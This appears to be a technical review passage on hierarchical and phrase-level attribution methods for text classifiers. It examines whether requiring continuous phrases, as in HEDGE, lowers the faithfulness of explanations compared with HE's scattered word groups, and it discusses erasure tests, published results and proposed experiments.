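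In the LIME version, Ju and colleagues reuse the original random samples, because drawing new ones for every pair would be slow and would add noise to the scores. To remove a group, they drop the samples that contain it, which leaves about half for the fit. They also stop after ten layers. Each layer comes from a separate set of linear fits, so scores from different layers aren't comparable, and a reader can't use them to tell whether a merged group matters more than its parts.

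The attribution method also affects which groups form, so the leave-one-out and LIME versions can produce different hierarchies for the same prediction. Ju and colleagues consider this reasonable because the two methods' scores mean different things.

HE compares only two groups at a time, so it can still miss combinations of three or more words. Suppose a text contains "great" three times and the toy classifier needs only one. Erasing any two of them changes nothing, so every pair of "greats" has an interaction score of 0 under leave-one-out, and the scores don't favor merging them. If HE did merge two of them, the third would interact strongly with that pair.

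### The case for continuous phrases

ACD and HEDGE both follow the continuous-phrase rule, which requires every group to be an unbroken stretch of text. Ju and colleagues call this the connecting rule and concede that it is consistent with how people read. Scattered words may be hard to interpret as a unit, and the experiments on highlighted text suggest that readers combine neighbouring words into phrases even when the words have separate scores.

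In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) want explanations to connect distant parts of a text, but they object that a group of arbitrary tokens would mean little to users. In their dataset, annotators explained 7,071 examples of entailment and fact checking by linking a continuous phrase in one part of the input to a continuous phrase in the other, however far apart the two were. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", for example, they would link "two women" to "two men" and "are running" to "are walking", and mark both pairs as opposites.

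Continuous groups are also easier to draw. When every group is an unbroken stretch of words, the hierarchy forms a tree over the sentence with the words in their original order and no crossing branches. Readers can follow a branch upwards to see how a phrase grows and where its score changes.

Requiring continuous phrases also leaves fewer groups to test. A 20-word sentence has 210 continuous phrases, compared with over a million possible groups of words. For the first merge, a method compares only 19 neighbouring pairs instead of 190. If HE merged only neighbours and used leave-one-out as its attribution method, it would need at most 54 interaction scores for the whole sentence instead of 361.

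Requiring continuous phrases might also suit the models better than its critics think, because words that modify each other are often next to each other. For one positive review, HEDGE showed that BERT used the phrase "not a bad", whereas an LSTM missed the negation and classified the review as negative.

Chen and colleagues tested how much word position matters by moving the words of HEDGE's top-scoring phrase to random places in the sentence. This lowered BERT's probability for its prediction by an average of 0.124 on SST-2 and 0.103 on IMDb, so the position of these words mattered to the model. The drop was much smaller for the two older networks, at 0.05 or less. But the experiment didn't move the words of other phrases for comparison, so some of the drop may come from disordering the sentence. It also can't show whether BERT used other combinations of words that weren't next to each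 other.

### The case against continuous phrases

Ju and colleagues have two objections to requiring continuous phrases. One is that combining only neighbouring text is incompatible with how current models work. BERT, GPT and most other modern language models use self-attention, which relates every word to every other word in parallel, so a word can influence a distant word without passing information through its neighbours.

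This shows that distant words can interact, but a model with self-attention can still rely mostly on nearby words for a given prediction. Even so, a method meant to discover which words interact shouldn't rule out most of the possible answers in advance.

Ju and colleagues also object that many tasks require evidence from different parts of a text. In the hotel example, "available" and "has a" are in different sentences. The shortest continuous phrase that contains both is "available every morning The hotel has a", in which four of the seven words are irrelevant to the combination. A method that follows the rule can give that phrase a high score, but the reader can't tell which of its words are responsible. In Ju and colleagues' own entailment example, the rule kept the two pieces of evidence in separate groups until the whole text had become one group.

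The same can happen within one sentence. From "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", HE forms the group "courage, is inspiring". A continuous phrase containing both parts would also include "repression", which by itself suggests a negative review.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues found some evidence that models use separated phrases. They erased the phrase pairs linked in their annotations from the inputs of six BERT and RoBERTa models and adjusted the results for the number of tokens removed. For the shortest marked phrases, erasing the pairs most relevant to the label lowered the models' confidence more than erasing random pairs. It also lowered confidence more than erasing one marked phrase and one random phrase, except when the label was entailment in SNLI. This suggests that both phrases in a pair usually mattered, but two phrases can both matter without interacting.

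The advantage mostly disappeared in the fact-checking data when the marked phrases were longer. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that these phrases contained too many irrelevant words. Requiring continuous phrases can therefore be a drawback even when an explanation is allowed to link distant phrases, because a complete phrase often includes words the model did not need.

Large language models also face tasks that require combining evidence from distant parts of a text. In an example from *CafGa*, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. One sentence stated that the restaurant served only steak tartare, and a later one stated that the customer did not want to eat raw meat. The decision required both facts. When a user separated the relevant phrases from the rest of their sentences, the tool's erasure-based score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. However, CafGa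 gives each segment its own Shapley value, so it shows that both facts mattered but does not score their combination.

Like HE, the method in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) allows scattered groups. It sorts the words of two sentences into groups, which can contain words from both sentences, and learns how important each group is. It then keeps or masks all the words of a group together. But it does not build a hierarchy, so it can't show how small groups combine into larger ones.

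### What the page loses without the rule

HE prints its hierarchy in rows. It cannot draw a tree because a group may contain words from opposite ends of a sentence, with other groups in between. The bottom row contains all the single words. Each merge has its own row, which shows only the newly formed group and its score, with the words in their original columns and gaps where the other words would be.

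Ju and colleagues give an example from a positive review: "A beguiling splash of pastel colors and prankish comedy from Disney." The table lists the groups HE formed in its first six merges, in order.

| Merge | Group shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | beguiling … comedy |
| 2 | beguiling splash … comedy |
| 3 | beguiling splash … prankish comedy |
| 4 | A beguiling splash … prankish comedy |
| 5 | A beguiling splash … colors … prankish comedy |
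| 6 | A beguiling splash … pastel colors … prankish comedy |

The first row connects a word of praise with the noun "comedy" seven words later. HEDGE could not have grouped these two words without including everything between them. But "pastel colors", which most readers would treat as one phrase, never appears as its own group, because "colors" joins the main group one step before "pastel" does.

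This example is fairly easy to follow because every merge adds one word to the same group, but in other texts several groups grow at the same time. In the paper's buffet example, one row shows "has a" merging with "available", but "has a" was formed in an earlier row, and the rows in between may show other merges. Readers have to remember which groups already exist and look back through the display to compare a new group's score with the scores of its parts, whereas a tree shows those parts directly below the group.

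Ju and colleagues write that their displays are easy for people to read, but they did not test this. They argue that a human evaluation would have to be very large to give objective and stable results. Instead, they published the displays for all 3,742 explanations they evaluated. HE did better than HEDGE in their erasure tests, but those tests don't measure whether HE's explanations are harder to understand than HEDGE's, or by how much.

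### A faster way to form scattered groups

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, tried to form scattered groups faster. Their Poincaré method is named after a model of hyperbolic space, a curved geometry well suited to representing trees because the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre.

The method first learns two ways of projecting a classifier's word vectors into this space. The first places texts close to a point that represents their label. The second arranges words by grammatical structure, with a word's distance from the centre showing its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The method then gives every pair of words a cost, which is low if the pair contributes strongly to the prediction and its words are close together in the first projection and near the top of the grammatical tree. It estimates contributions from the drop in probability when words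 are left out, instead of using a full Shapley calculation.

Finally, it sorts the pairs and joins those with the lowest cost first. This resembles building a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point at the lowest total cost. The cost doesn't depend on where words appear in the sentence, so distant words can join as easily as neighbours.

On Yelp reviews, the Poincaré method took an average of 2.2 seconds to build a hierarchy. HE took 16.2 seconds with leave-one-out and 20.4 with LIME, while HEDGE took 70.3. HEDGE was the slowest even though it considers only continuous phrases. That rule reduces the number of candidates, but testing each one can take so long that the method is still slower overall.

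The Poincaré paper lists the computation needed to build a hierarchy as growing with $n^3$ for HE and $n^2 \log n$ for its own method. Ju and colleagues, who count interaction scores, give $n^2$ for HE with leave-one-out. The $n^3$ figure may also include searching all the pairs again at every merge. The measured times are more useful for choosing between the methods, though they leave out training the Poincaré method's two projections.

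The greater concern is that a group may reflect the structure of English more than anything the classifier did. The Poincaré method does not require grouped words to be adjacent, but it can assume that grammatically related words belong together. For the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", it grouped "center", "temperature", "the" and "earth" when it took grammar into account. When the researchers set the weight of grammar to zero, the other "the" replaced "center", although the classifier had not changed. Chen, Li and colleagues see this as evidence that grammar makes explanations more convincing.

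Chen, Li and colleagues also compare the Poincaré method's groups with HE's for a positive review of *My Big Fat Greek Wedding*. The Poincaré method combined "delightful", "out" and "humor", whereas HE combined "stereotypes", "in" and "delightful". They prefer the first group because it fits the positive label better. That makes it more plausible, but the classifier may have combined "stereotypes" with "delightful". Their erasure tests give little evidence about whether the groups are faithful, because they scored and ranked each word separately for those tests.

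## What does the ablation of the continuous-phrase rule show?

HE can run with or without the continuous-phrase rule, so researchers can test whether the rule makes explanations less faithful. Ju and colleagues ran this ablation in 2023. HE scored better without the rule on both datasets, and they concluded that the rule is detrimental. But several features of the test favoured the unrestricted version, and the published text does not include the size of the difference.

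### The scores before the ablation

Ju and colleagues trained one BERT-base classifier on SST-2 and another on MNLI, an entailment dataset similar to SNLI. The classifiers were 91.7% and 83.9% accurate. The explanations covered the SST-2 development set, about 870 sentences, and 1,000 MNLI examples. Half of the MNLI examples came from the same kinds of sources as the training data, and half came from other kinds.

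For each explanation, they deleted the top 10% or 20% of the words or replaced them with padding tokens. They report AOPC separately at 10% and 20%, in percentage points. L-Shapley approximates Shapley values by using only nearby words.

| Test | Leave-one-out | L-Shapley | LIME | ACD | HEDGE | HE with leave-one-out | HE with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, padding, 10% | 34.8 | 31.9 | 39.3 | 31.9 | 34.3 | 43.9 | 42.0 |
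| SST-2, padding, 20% | 43.3 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
| SST-2, deletion, 10% | 34.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 31.1 | 34.0 | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| SST-2, deletion, 20% | 42.0 | 45.6 | 55.8 | 39.0 | 44.1 | 56.3 | 61.9 |
| MNLI, padding, 10% | 64.5 | 62.1 | 73.4 | 60.5 | 68.2 | 76.3 | 80.1 |
| MNLI, padding, 20% | 65.8 | 67.4 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 70.9 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| MNLI, deletion, 10% | 66.5 | 69.2 | 76.6 | 59.5 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 83.2 |
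| MNLI, deletion, 20% | 68.2 | 71.8 | 78.9 | 61.1 | 70.9 | 76.8 | 87.3 |
| Average | 52.5 | 53.5 | 62.5 | 47.9 | 54.7 | 63.6 | 68.5 |

Making the method hierarchical raised the average by 11.1 points for leave-one-out and by 6.0 for LIME. Both versions of HE also scored well above HEDGE and ACD, which allow only continuous phrases.

An erasure test needs a list of words, but a hierarchy consists of overlapping groups. Ju and colleagues therefore sort the groups by score and go through them in order, erasing each group that still fits within the cut and skipping any that doesn't. Suppose the cut allows four words and the top non-overlapping groups have five, three, two and one words. The test skips the group of five, erases the group of three, skips the pair and erases the single word.

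### Why these gains do not isolate the rule

Plain leave-one-out gives a 20-word sentence 20 scores, while HE gives it 39, because it also scores every merged group. The extra scores help HE in the padding test even if the groups are meaningless. Ju and colleagues compute leave-one-out scores by padding words, so a group's score is the fall in probability when padding replaces the whole group. If a group is exactly the set of words that the test replaces, the test repeats a measurement HE has already made. In effect, HE has tried several sets of words in advance and selected the one with the largest fall.

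HEDGE follows the continuous-phrase rule, but it also splits the text from the top down, measures interactions differently, and scores a phrase by padding all the other words. Any of these differences could explain why HE with leave-one-out scored 8.9 points higher than HEDGE.

A method can also reach a score of this size without scattered groups. Plain LIME, which scores only single words, averaged 62.5, almost as high as the 63.6 of HE with leave-one-out, and scored better in three of the eight tests.

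LIME's score is uncertain. It averaged only 56.2 in Ju and colleagues' 2022 preprint, although the scores for leave-one-out, L-Shapley, ACD and HEDGE are the same in the preprint and the published paper. LIME's score differs possibly because the published paper reports the best of ten runs for plain LIME. Ju and colleagues did this to be fair, because they had tested each layer of HE with LIME separately and kept the best result. They don't say whether they chose the best run for each text or for a whole dataset. Choosing it for each text could raise the average by several points, but choosing it for a whole dataset would probably make little difference, because an average over about 1,000 texts varies little between runs. HE with LIME would have scored 12.3 points above plain LIME, instead of 6.0, if the comparison had used the preprint's figure for LIME.

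The unchanged scores for HEDGE and ACD are puzzling because the two versions of the paper describe different ways of picking words from groups. In the preprint, Ju and colleagues divided a group's score equally among its words, but in the published paper they ranked groups by their total scores. If they reused the preprint's scores, the table compares HEDGE and HE under different procedures.

### The ablation itself

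The ablation avoids most of these problems by comparing versions of HE with each other. All use leave-one-out and build a full hierarchy, and they differ only in which groups they merge. The normal version merges the two groups with the strongest interaction, wherever they are in the text. HE-adjacent merges the two neighbouring groups with the strongest interaction, so it follows the continuous-phrase rule. HE-random merges groups at random.

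| Comparison | What changes | Result on SST-2 | Result on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HE-random against plain leave-one-out | Adds groups, chosen blindly | Slightly better | Almost no improvement |
| HE-adjacent against HE-random | Chooses groups by interaction and makes them continuous | Better | Better |
| Normal HE against HE-adjacent | Allows scattered groups | Better | Better |

The comparison between HE-random and leave-one-out shows that scoring more groups is not enough to produce the gains. Ju and colleagues suggest that HE-random helped slightly on SST-2 because random groups more often contain a meaningful combination when sentences are short. HE-adjacent's lead over HE-random might come from choosing groups by their interactions or from keeping phrases intact. Ju and colleagues did not include a version that merges random neighbours, which would separate these two explanations.

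Only the comparison between normal HE and HE-adjacent tests the rule. Ju and colleagues plot these results and describe their ranking but don't state the size of any difference, so the rule might lower AOPC by one point or by ten.

The preprint gives some further support, reporting the same order between the two versions on both datasets at every cut. Its word-picking procedure was different, so the order does not depend entirely on the published procedure. However, its ablation used only padding and measured the classifier's accuracy instead of the fall in probability. These measures can differ, although Ju and colleagues describe them as essentially the same. If erasing some words lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-class task, AOPC records a fall of 0.40 while accuracy stays the same.

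### What kind of interaction the test rewards

The erasure test records which words an explanation selects, but not how it groups them. In the hotel example, the classifier combined "available" with "has a". With the invented probabilities from the previous section, the scattered group of three words scores 0.45, "available" scores 0.40 and "has a" scores 0.35. Suppose these are the highest-scoring groups and the cut allows three words. Normal HE would select the scattered group, and HE-adjacent would select "available" and then "has a". These are the same three words, so both methods would get the same AOPC, although only normal HE would show the reader that the classifier combined them.

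Scattered groups have a clear advantage when distant words duplicate each other. For example, a long review might have a "great" at each end when the toy classifier needs only one. Normal HE merges the two words into a group with a score of 0.8. In HE-adjacent, each "great" scores 0, and any phrase that contains both is too long for the cut. The measured drop might then be 0.8 for normal HE and 0 for HE-adjacent.

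The ablation may therefore mainly measure how often distant words provide redundant evidence. This redundancy is a real property of the classifier, and an explanation that misses it is less faithful. But Ju and colleagues argued against the rule because tasks require models to combine different pieces of evidence. When two pieces are both necessary, erasing either one alone lowers the probability, so grouping them correctly adds little to the score.

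The published way of picking words can also put HE-adjacent at a disadvantage. For example, "superb" might score 0.30 and "inspiring" 0.25 in distant parts of the text, while a four-word phrase containing "superb" scores 0.32. If the test erases four words, it would choose that phrase first because its total is highest, and "inspiring" would stay in the text. Erasing "superb" and "inspiring" together might have lowered the probability by 0.55. The preprint's procedure largely avoids this problem because the phrase scores only 0.08 per word. Normal HE still did better under that procedure, so the problem can't explain the whole result, but it may have widened the published gap.

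### Padding and the size of the search

Tests tend to favour methods that erase words as they do, and HE with leave-one-out replaces words with padding, as half of the tests here do. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that AOPC tends to give higher scores to erasure-based methods such as leave-one-out. All four had earlier co-written *Logic Traps*, which argued against using such tests for quantitative comparisons. They defend using them here by noting that there is no standard alternative, that they used two erasure rules, and that HE introduces no new way of scoring words.

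This is a reasonable defence of the ablation, because normal HE and HE-adjacent both use padded leave-one-out scores, so much of the advantage should cancel out. The main results are also somewhat reassuring, because most of HE's gain remained when the erasure rule changed. HE with leave-one-out beat plain leave-one-out by an average of 12.3 points when the test padded words and by 9.9 when it deleted them. However, there are no such figures for HE-adjacent.

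But the advantage may not cancel out completely, because normal HE has many more pairs to choose from. For the first merge in a 20-word sentence, it has 190 instead of 19. Some of these pairs will seem to interact only because the classifier reacts oddly to padding. If the interaction scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 19 would average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 190 about 2.7. The padding test would then reproduce some of the same odd reactions, and they would count as evidence that the groups are faithful.

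HE-random doesn't control for this. It has the same freedom to form scattered groups, but it doesn't compare any candidates before merging.

Almost any restriction on a search tends to lower the best score it can find, even a restriction with no connection to language. In Zhou and Shah's beam search, scores rose as the search kept more partial rankings at each step, though the improvement was small beyond ten. We should still expect normal HE to have some advantage, whether or not requiring continuous phrases is a particularly bad restriction.

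For someone choosing between these two versions of HE, the rule is harmful because it excludes good candidates. This does not show that distant words are especially important, because a rule that excluded the same number of pairs at random might have done just as much damage.

### One model and one kind of test

The ablation used only one trained classifier per dataset, so it also can't show whether the methods would rank in the same order for a classifier trained from a different random start. The number of texts is less of a problem. If the fall in probability has a standard deviation of 45 points across texts, the average over 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 11.1-point gain over leave-one-out is much too large to be a sampling accident, but a difference of one or two points between normal HE and HE-adjacent could be one. Both versions explain the same predictions,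 so Ju and colleagues could have calculated a more precise interval from the difference on each text.

The ablation also measures only what happens when the selected words are removed. A sufficiency test, which keeps those words and removes the rest, might give a different result. A continuous phrase often includes words that have little influence by themselves, so erasing the phrase uses up part of the removal on words that barely matter. When the phrase is kept instead, those words may help the model interpret the important ones.

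### What a stronger ablation would need

To show that the continuous-phrase rule itself does harm, researchers would have to compare HE-adjacent with a version that searches equally many merges but ignores continuity. One way is to assign the words a random order, leave the text unchanged, and allow merges only between neighbours in that order. This version would also start with 19 pairs, but its groups would usually be scattered across the text. If HE-adjacent scored higher, searching real phrases would be better than searching arbitrary groups, and normal HE's lead would be due to its wider search. If HE-adjacent scored lower, continuity would be a poor restriction.

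HE-adjacent needs far fewer interaction scores than normal HE, so researchers could also increase its number of model runs to match. It could use the extra runs to keep several partial hierarchies at each step and choose the best one at the end.

The test should erase words differently from the attribution method. HE with leave-one-out replaces words with padding, so the test could replace them with likely substitutes instead, or use a classifier trained to accept masked texts. Measuring sufficiency as well as comprehensiveness would show whether the rule lowers faithfulness in general or only affects scores on one kind of test.

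Planting a known interaction in the data would let researchers check the groups directly, which AOPC cannot do. They could insert two invented tokens that indicate one label when they match and the other when they differ, so that neither predicts the label alone. They could then vary the distance between the tokens and record when each version merges them. If 20 words separate the tokens, HE-adjacent can only join them in a group of at least 22 words, while normal HE should be able to merge them immediately. When the tokens are next to each other, both versions should find them, and HE-adjacent might do better because it has fewer misleading pairs to consider.

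Researchers should repeat the comparison with several independently trained classifiers and report intervals for the difference between the two versions. They should also show readers both kinds of hierarchy and ask how easy each is to follow, since the rule is meant to help readers. The original experiment didn't involve readers, so it measured only one side of the trade-off. Researchers should also test whether readers can predict the effect of changing a text, because ratings alone would not show whether they had understood the groups.

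### What later studies add

No later study seems to meet these requirements, but some provide partial evidence. Chen, Li and colleagues reran HE and HEDGE when they evaluated their Poincaré method. They used BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film review sentences, and TREC, a set of questions classified by the type of answer they require. The table gives AOPC as a fall in probability, averaged over the 10% and 20% cuts and five random seeds.

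| Method | Rotten Tomatoes, deletion | Rotten Tomatoes, padding | TREC, deletion | TREC, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.111 | 0.139 | 0.074 | 0.098 |
| HE with leave-one-out | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.081 |
| HE with LIME | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.063 |

Each version of HE beat HEDGE in only one of the four comparisons, though both had beaten it easily in the original experiment. This casts doubt on how general HE's advantage is. It is weak evidence about the rule, because HEDGE and HE differ in so many other ways. The scores are also suspiciously low. HE with leave-one-out averaged about 0.51 on Rotten Tomatoes in the original experiment but 0.09 here on SST-2, which contains sentences from the same source. The two teams must have implemented something differently. Chen, Li and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which scored at least 0.179 in every column.

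In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) came closer to testing what explanations lose by using continuous phrases. They compared explanations that highlight single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of continuous phrases. Each pair links the two parts of an input, such as a claim and the evidence for it. They made this comparison twelve times, using three attribution techniques with two models, BERT and BART (an older model that both reads and generates text), on two datasets, SNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

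Phrases contain more words than single tokens, so Sun and colleagues erased or kept the same number of tokens for every type of explanation and counted how often the model's prediction changed. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven comparisons, token pairs in five, and phrase pairs in none. But phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven comparisons, and single tokens in three.

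Sun and colleagues suggest that comprehensiveness is low because phrases often include tokens that don't contribute directly to the prediction, and that sufficiency is better because the phrases are coherent. This supports the suspicion that Ju and colleagues' ablation shows only the less favourable side of continuous phrases. However, the sufficiency result is weaker on FEVER, where phrase pairs did not clearly beat a random selection of tokens.

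Sun and colleagues also used a second model as a simulated reader. Phrase pairs helped it most in nine of the twelve comparisons, raising its F1 score by up to 7.9 points compared with no explanation. Human readers might not benefit in the same way.

But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the continuous-phrase rule. Sun and colleagues formed the phrase pairs with an algorithm that clusters interacting tokens, then averaged the token scores within each pair. A difference between phrase pairs and token pairs might come from the clustering, the averaging or the extra words. Phrase pairs can also connect distant parts of a text, whereas HE-adjacent can connect them only by including everything in between. The researchers left out larger decoder-only models, the type behind most current chatbots, because of the computation required. Sun's 2026 thesis reprints the study without adding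 them.

#### Large language models

Work on large language models shows that interactions are important. *SPEX* (2025) looks for a small number of strong interactions in inputs with up to about 1,000 parts. In its tests, it was significantly more faithful than LIME and Banzhaf values, which are similar to Shapley values but give every subset of the other words equal weight. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) fits decision trees to the model's outputs for masked inputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees. It reduced the number of model runs by a factor of ten and reconstructed the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that give each part a single score.

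These results support scoring groups as well as single words, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from groups whose words are far apart. If most of the useful interactions are between neighbouring words, a method that follows the continuous-phrase rule could capture nearly all of the benefit.

Other methods for large language models use continuous units to save computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) scores whole paragraphs by removing them, then tests only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) presents MExGen, which similarly works from large units such as paragraphs down to phrases or words. This approach can miss repeated evidence. If two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either one alone may barely change the response, so AttriBoT could discard both before testing their sentences. Removing both together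 would show that the model needed one of them.

The human judgements in *CafGa* do concern a large language model, but they compare user-made explanations with those of two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. The four judges preferred MExGen's explanations in 28% of cases and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. The explanations differed in who chose the groups and how finely they divided the text, so the preferences don't show whether readers want continuous groups.

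ProxySPEX could provide a more direct test. Researchers could fit it twice to the model's outputs on the same masked texts, once allowing all interactions and once allowing only those within continuous phrases. They could then compare how well each version predicts the model's outputs on new masked texts. A third version, limited to a random set of interactions as large as the phrase set, would control for the phrase version having fewer interactions to choose from.

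## Do other readability requirements also cost faithfulness?

In Ju and colleagues' ablation, requiring continuous phrases lowered the comprehensiveness of one attribution method. Researchers have also tried to make explanations easier to read by training classifiers that see only a short passage of a text, scoring whole sentences instead of words, training models to highlight the words that people would highlight, and telling language models to explain themselves in English or in simple language.

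These experiments differ in what they hold fixed. Ju and colleagues kept the same classifier and changed its explanations. If researchers change the classifier instead, its explanations may stay faithful while its predictions get worse, and an erasure test would not measure that decline.

### Classifiers that see only the rationale

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a text classifier from two networks. The generator reads the whole text and selects some of its words, and the encoder makes the prediction from those words alone. The researchers trained the two networks together and never showed them any human rationales. To get short and coherent selections, they added a penalty to the prediction error:

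$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

$z_t$ is 1 if the generator selects word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the selected words. The second term, the contiguity penalty, counts the places where a selected word is next to an unselected one. Four neighbouring words in the middle of a text have two such places, one at each end, while four scattered words have eight. Scattering the words therefore adds $6\lambda_2$ to the penalty, and training favours it only if it reduces the prediction error by more than that.

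Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other qualities. To predict the rating for appearance, the generator selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these were in sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance. An attention-based model that selected 13% of the words reached 80.6%. This comparison doesn't show what the contiguity penalty contributed, because the two models differ in other ways. The measure also favours models that select phrases, since the neighbours of a relevant word are usually in the same sentence. The researchers simply assumed that a short selection is easy to interpret.

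Like the word-selecting models in ERASER, such classifiers are faithful by construction, because the rationale can't omit any of the encoder's evidence. Requiring the rationale to be continuous doesn't change this, but it can make predictions less accurate. Suppose a review's verdict rests on two words that are too far apart to fit in one passage of the allowed length. An ordinary classifier that reads the full review can use both words, so an explanation that highlights one passage leaves a word out. A classifier that receives only the passage can't use the other word, so the explanation is complete, but the prediction may be wrong.

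#### Continuous and scattered rationales compared

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, measured this cost. They had found joint training unreliable, because the generator tended to select either the whole text or nothing. (Neither selection has any boundaries inside the text, so the contiguity penalty does nothing to prevent it.) Their own method, FRESH, trains its parts separately:

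1. Train a BERT classifier on full texts, and score the words of each text by attention or by gradient.
2. Extract a fixed share of each text, either the continuous passage with the highest total score or the top-scoring words wherever they are.
3. Train a new classifier on the extracted words only.

The scores from the first step don't have to be faithful, because the rationale explains only the new classifier. The table gives that classifier's F1 score with continuous rationales and then with scattered ones. The rationales contained 10% of the text for Evidence Inference, 30% for Movie Reviews and 20% for the other datasets. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and AGNews contains short news items to sort by topic.

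| Method | SST | AGNews | Evidence Inference | Movie Reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| FRESH, attention | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| FRESH, gradient | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| Lei and colleagues | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.62 / 0.64 |

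Continuity made little difference overall. Scattered rationales did better in seven of the 15 comparisons, continuous ones in six, and two were ties. The averages for FRESH are 0.776 for continuous rationales and 0.770 for scattered ones, although Jain and colleagues write that scattered words seem to have a slight advantage. Using only part of the text lowered scores much more. On SST, F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with either kind of rationale.

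The effect seems to depend on the task. Scattered words did better on AGNews with all three methods, perhaps because words that reveal a topic can be anywhere in a news item. Continuous passages did better on Evidence Inference with all three, perhaps because a trial report often states its result in one place. The second difference is less certain because the scores varied a lot between training runs.

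The loss may be small partly because FRESH trains its final classifier on the passages it will have to use. If a passage omits one piece of evidence, the classifier can learn to rely on other evidence, which is usually plentiful in a long film review. The classifiers in Ju and colleagues' ablation had learned from full texts, so they could not adapt to the explanations.

#### What readers gained

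Jain and colleagues also showed people the rationales for 100 test items from each of two datasets. Three annotators judged each rationale without seeing the rest of the review or passage. They chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and rated from 1 to 5 how easy the text was to read and understand. The study measured their accuracy against the correct label, not the classifier's prediction.

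| Rationale | Movie Reviews: accuracy | Confidence | Readability | MultiRC: accuracy | Confidence | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 0.99 | 3.44 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Random, continuous | 0.84 | 3.18 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | 0.65 | 2.09 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, continuous | 0.88 | 3.39 | 4.17 | 0.57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
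| Lei and colleagues, scattered | 0.84 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 0.66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| FRESH, continuous | 0.92 | 3.31 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | 0.87 | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |

Readers found the continuous version easier to read in all six comparisons, usually by more than a point. They were also more confident in all six and more accurate in five. With only 100 items, a gap such as 0.92 against 0.87 could easily be chance, but most of the readability gains are far too large to be. This is the best evidence so far that people benefit from continuous text. For FRESH, the classifier performed almost as well with the continuous version.

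The exception was on MultiRC, where readers were more confident with the continuous rationales from Lei and colleagues' method but were right only 57% of the time, compared with 66% for the scattered ones. Readability is also a poor guide to whether a passage is relevant. Randomly chosen passages from film reviews were about as readable as the passages people had marked.

The annotators tried to find the correct label, so the study shows that continuous rationales convey the content of a text better, but not that they help readers understand the classifier better. Testing that would require asking readers to predict the classifier's output.

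### Whole sentences instead of words

A sentence is easier to read than a handful of words taken from it, and a long prompt has far fewer sentences than words. Several attribution methods for large language models therefore score whole sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) developed an influential one, *ContextCite*, for models that answer questions about documents. It can also score documents, paragraphs or words, but they mainly used it to score sentences.

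ContextCite works much like LIME, but it erases whole sentences and records the probability of the model's original response. Its linear formula predicts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of the probability $p$ itself, because a linear formula can give values below 0 or above 1. The fit also pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 erasures were enough to explain a response to a text of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that needs even less computation for new texts. It uses a formula, trained in advance, that predicts a source's influence from the model's attention weights.

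Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, a contributive method should still point to that sentence, while a corroborative one may find nothing. Attribution in the contributive sense needs to be faithful, and they test it in two ways. One is the fall in the response's log-probability after erasing the top-ranked sentences. The other, the linear datamodeling score, checks whether the scores predict the effects of erasing random subsets:

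$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\tau \cdot v_1, \dots, \tau \cdot v_m\}\Bigr).$$

Here $v_i$ lists which sentences remain, $f(v_i)$ is the probability of the original response, $\tau$ contains the attribution scores, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Suppose three sentences score 2, 1 and 0. The predicted values are 3 for keeping the first two, 2 for keeping only the first, and 1 for keeping the last two. If the actual probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, they are in the same order as the predicted values, so the LDS is 1.

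#### What a larger unit can hide

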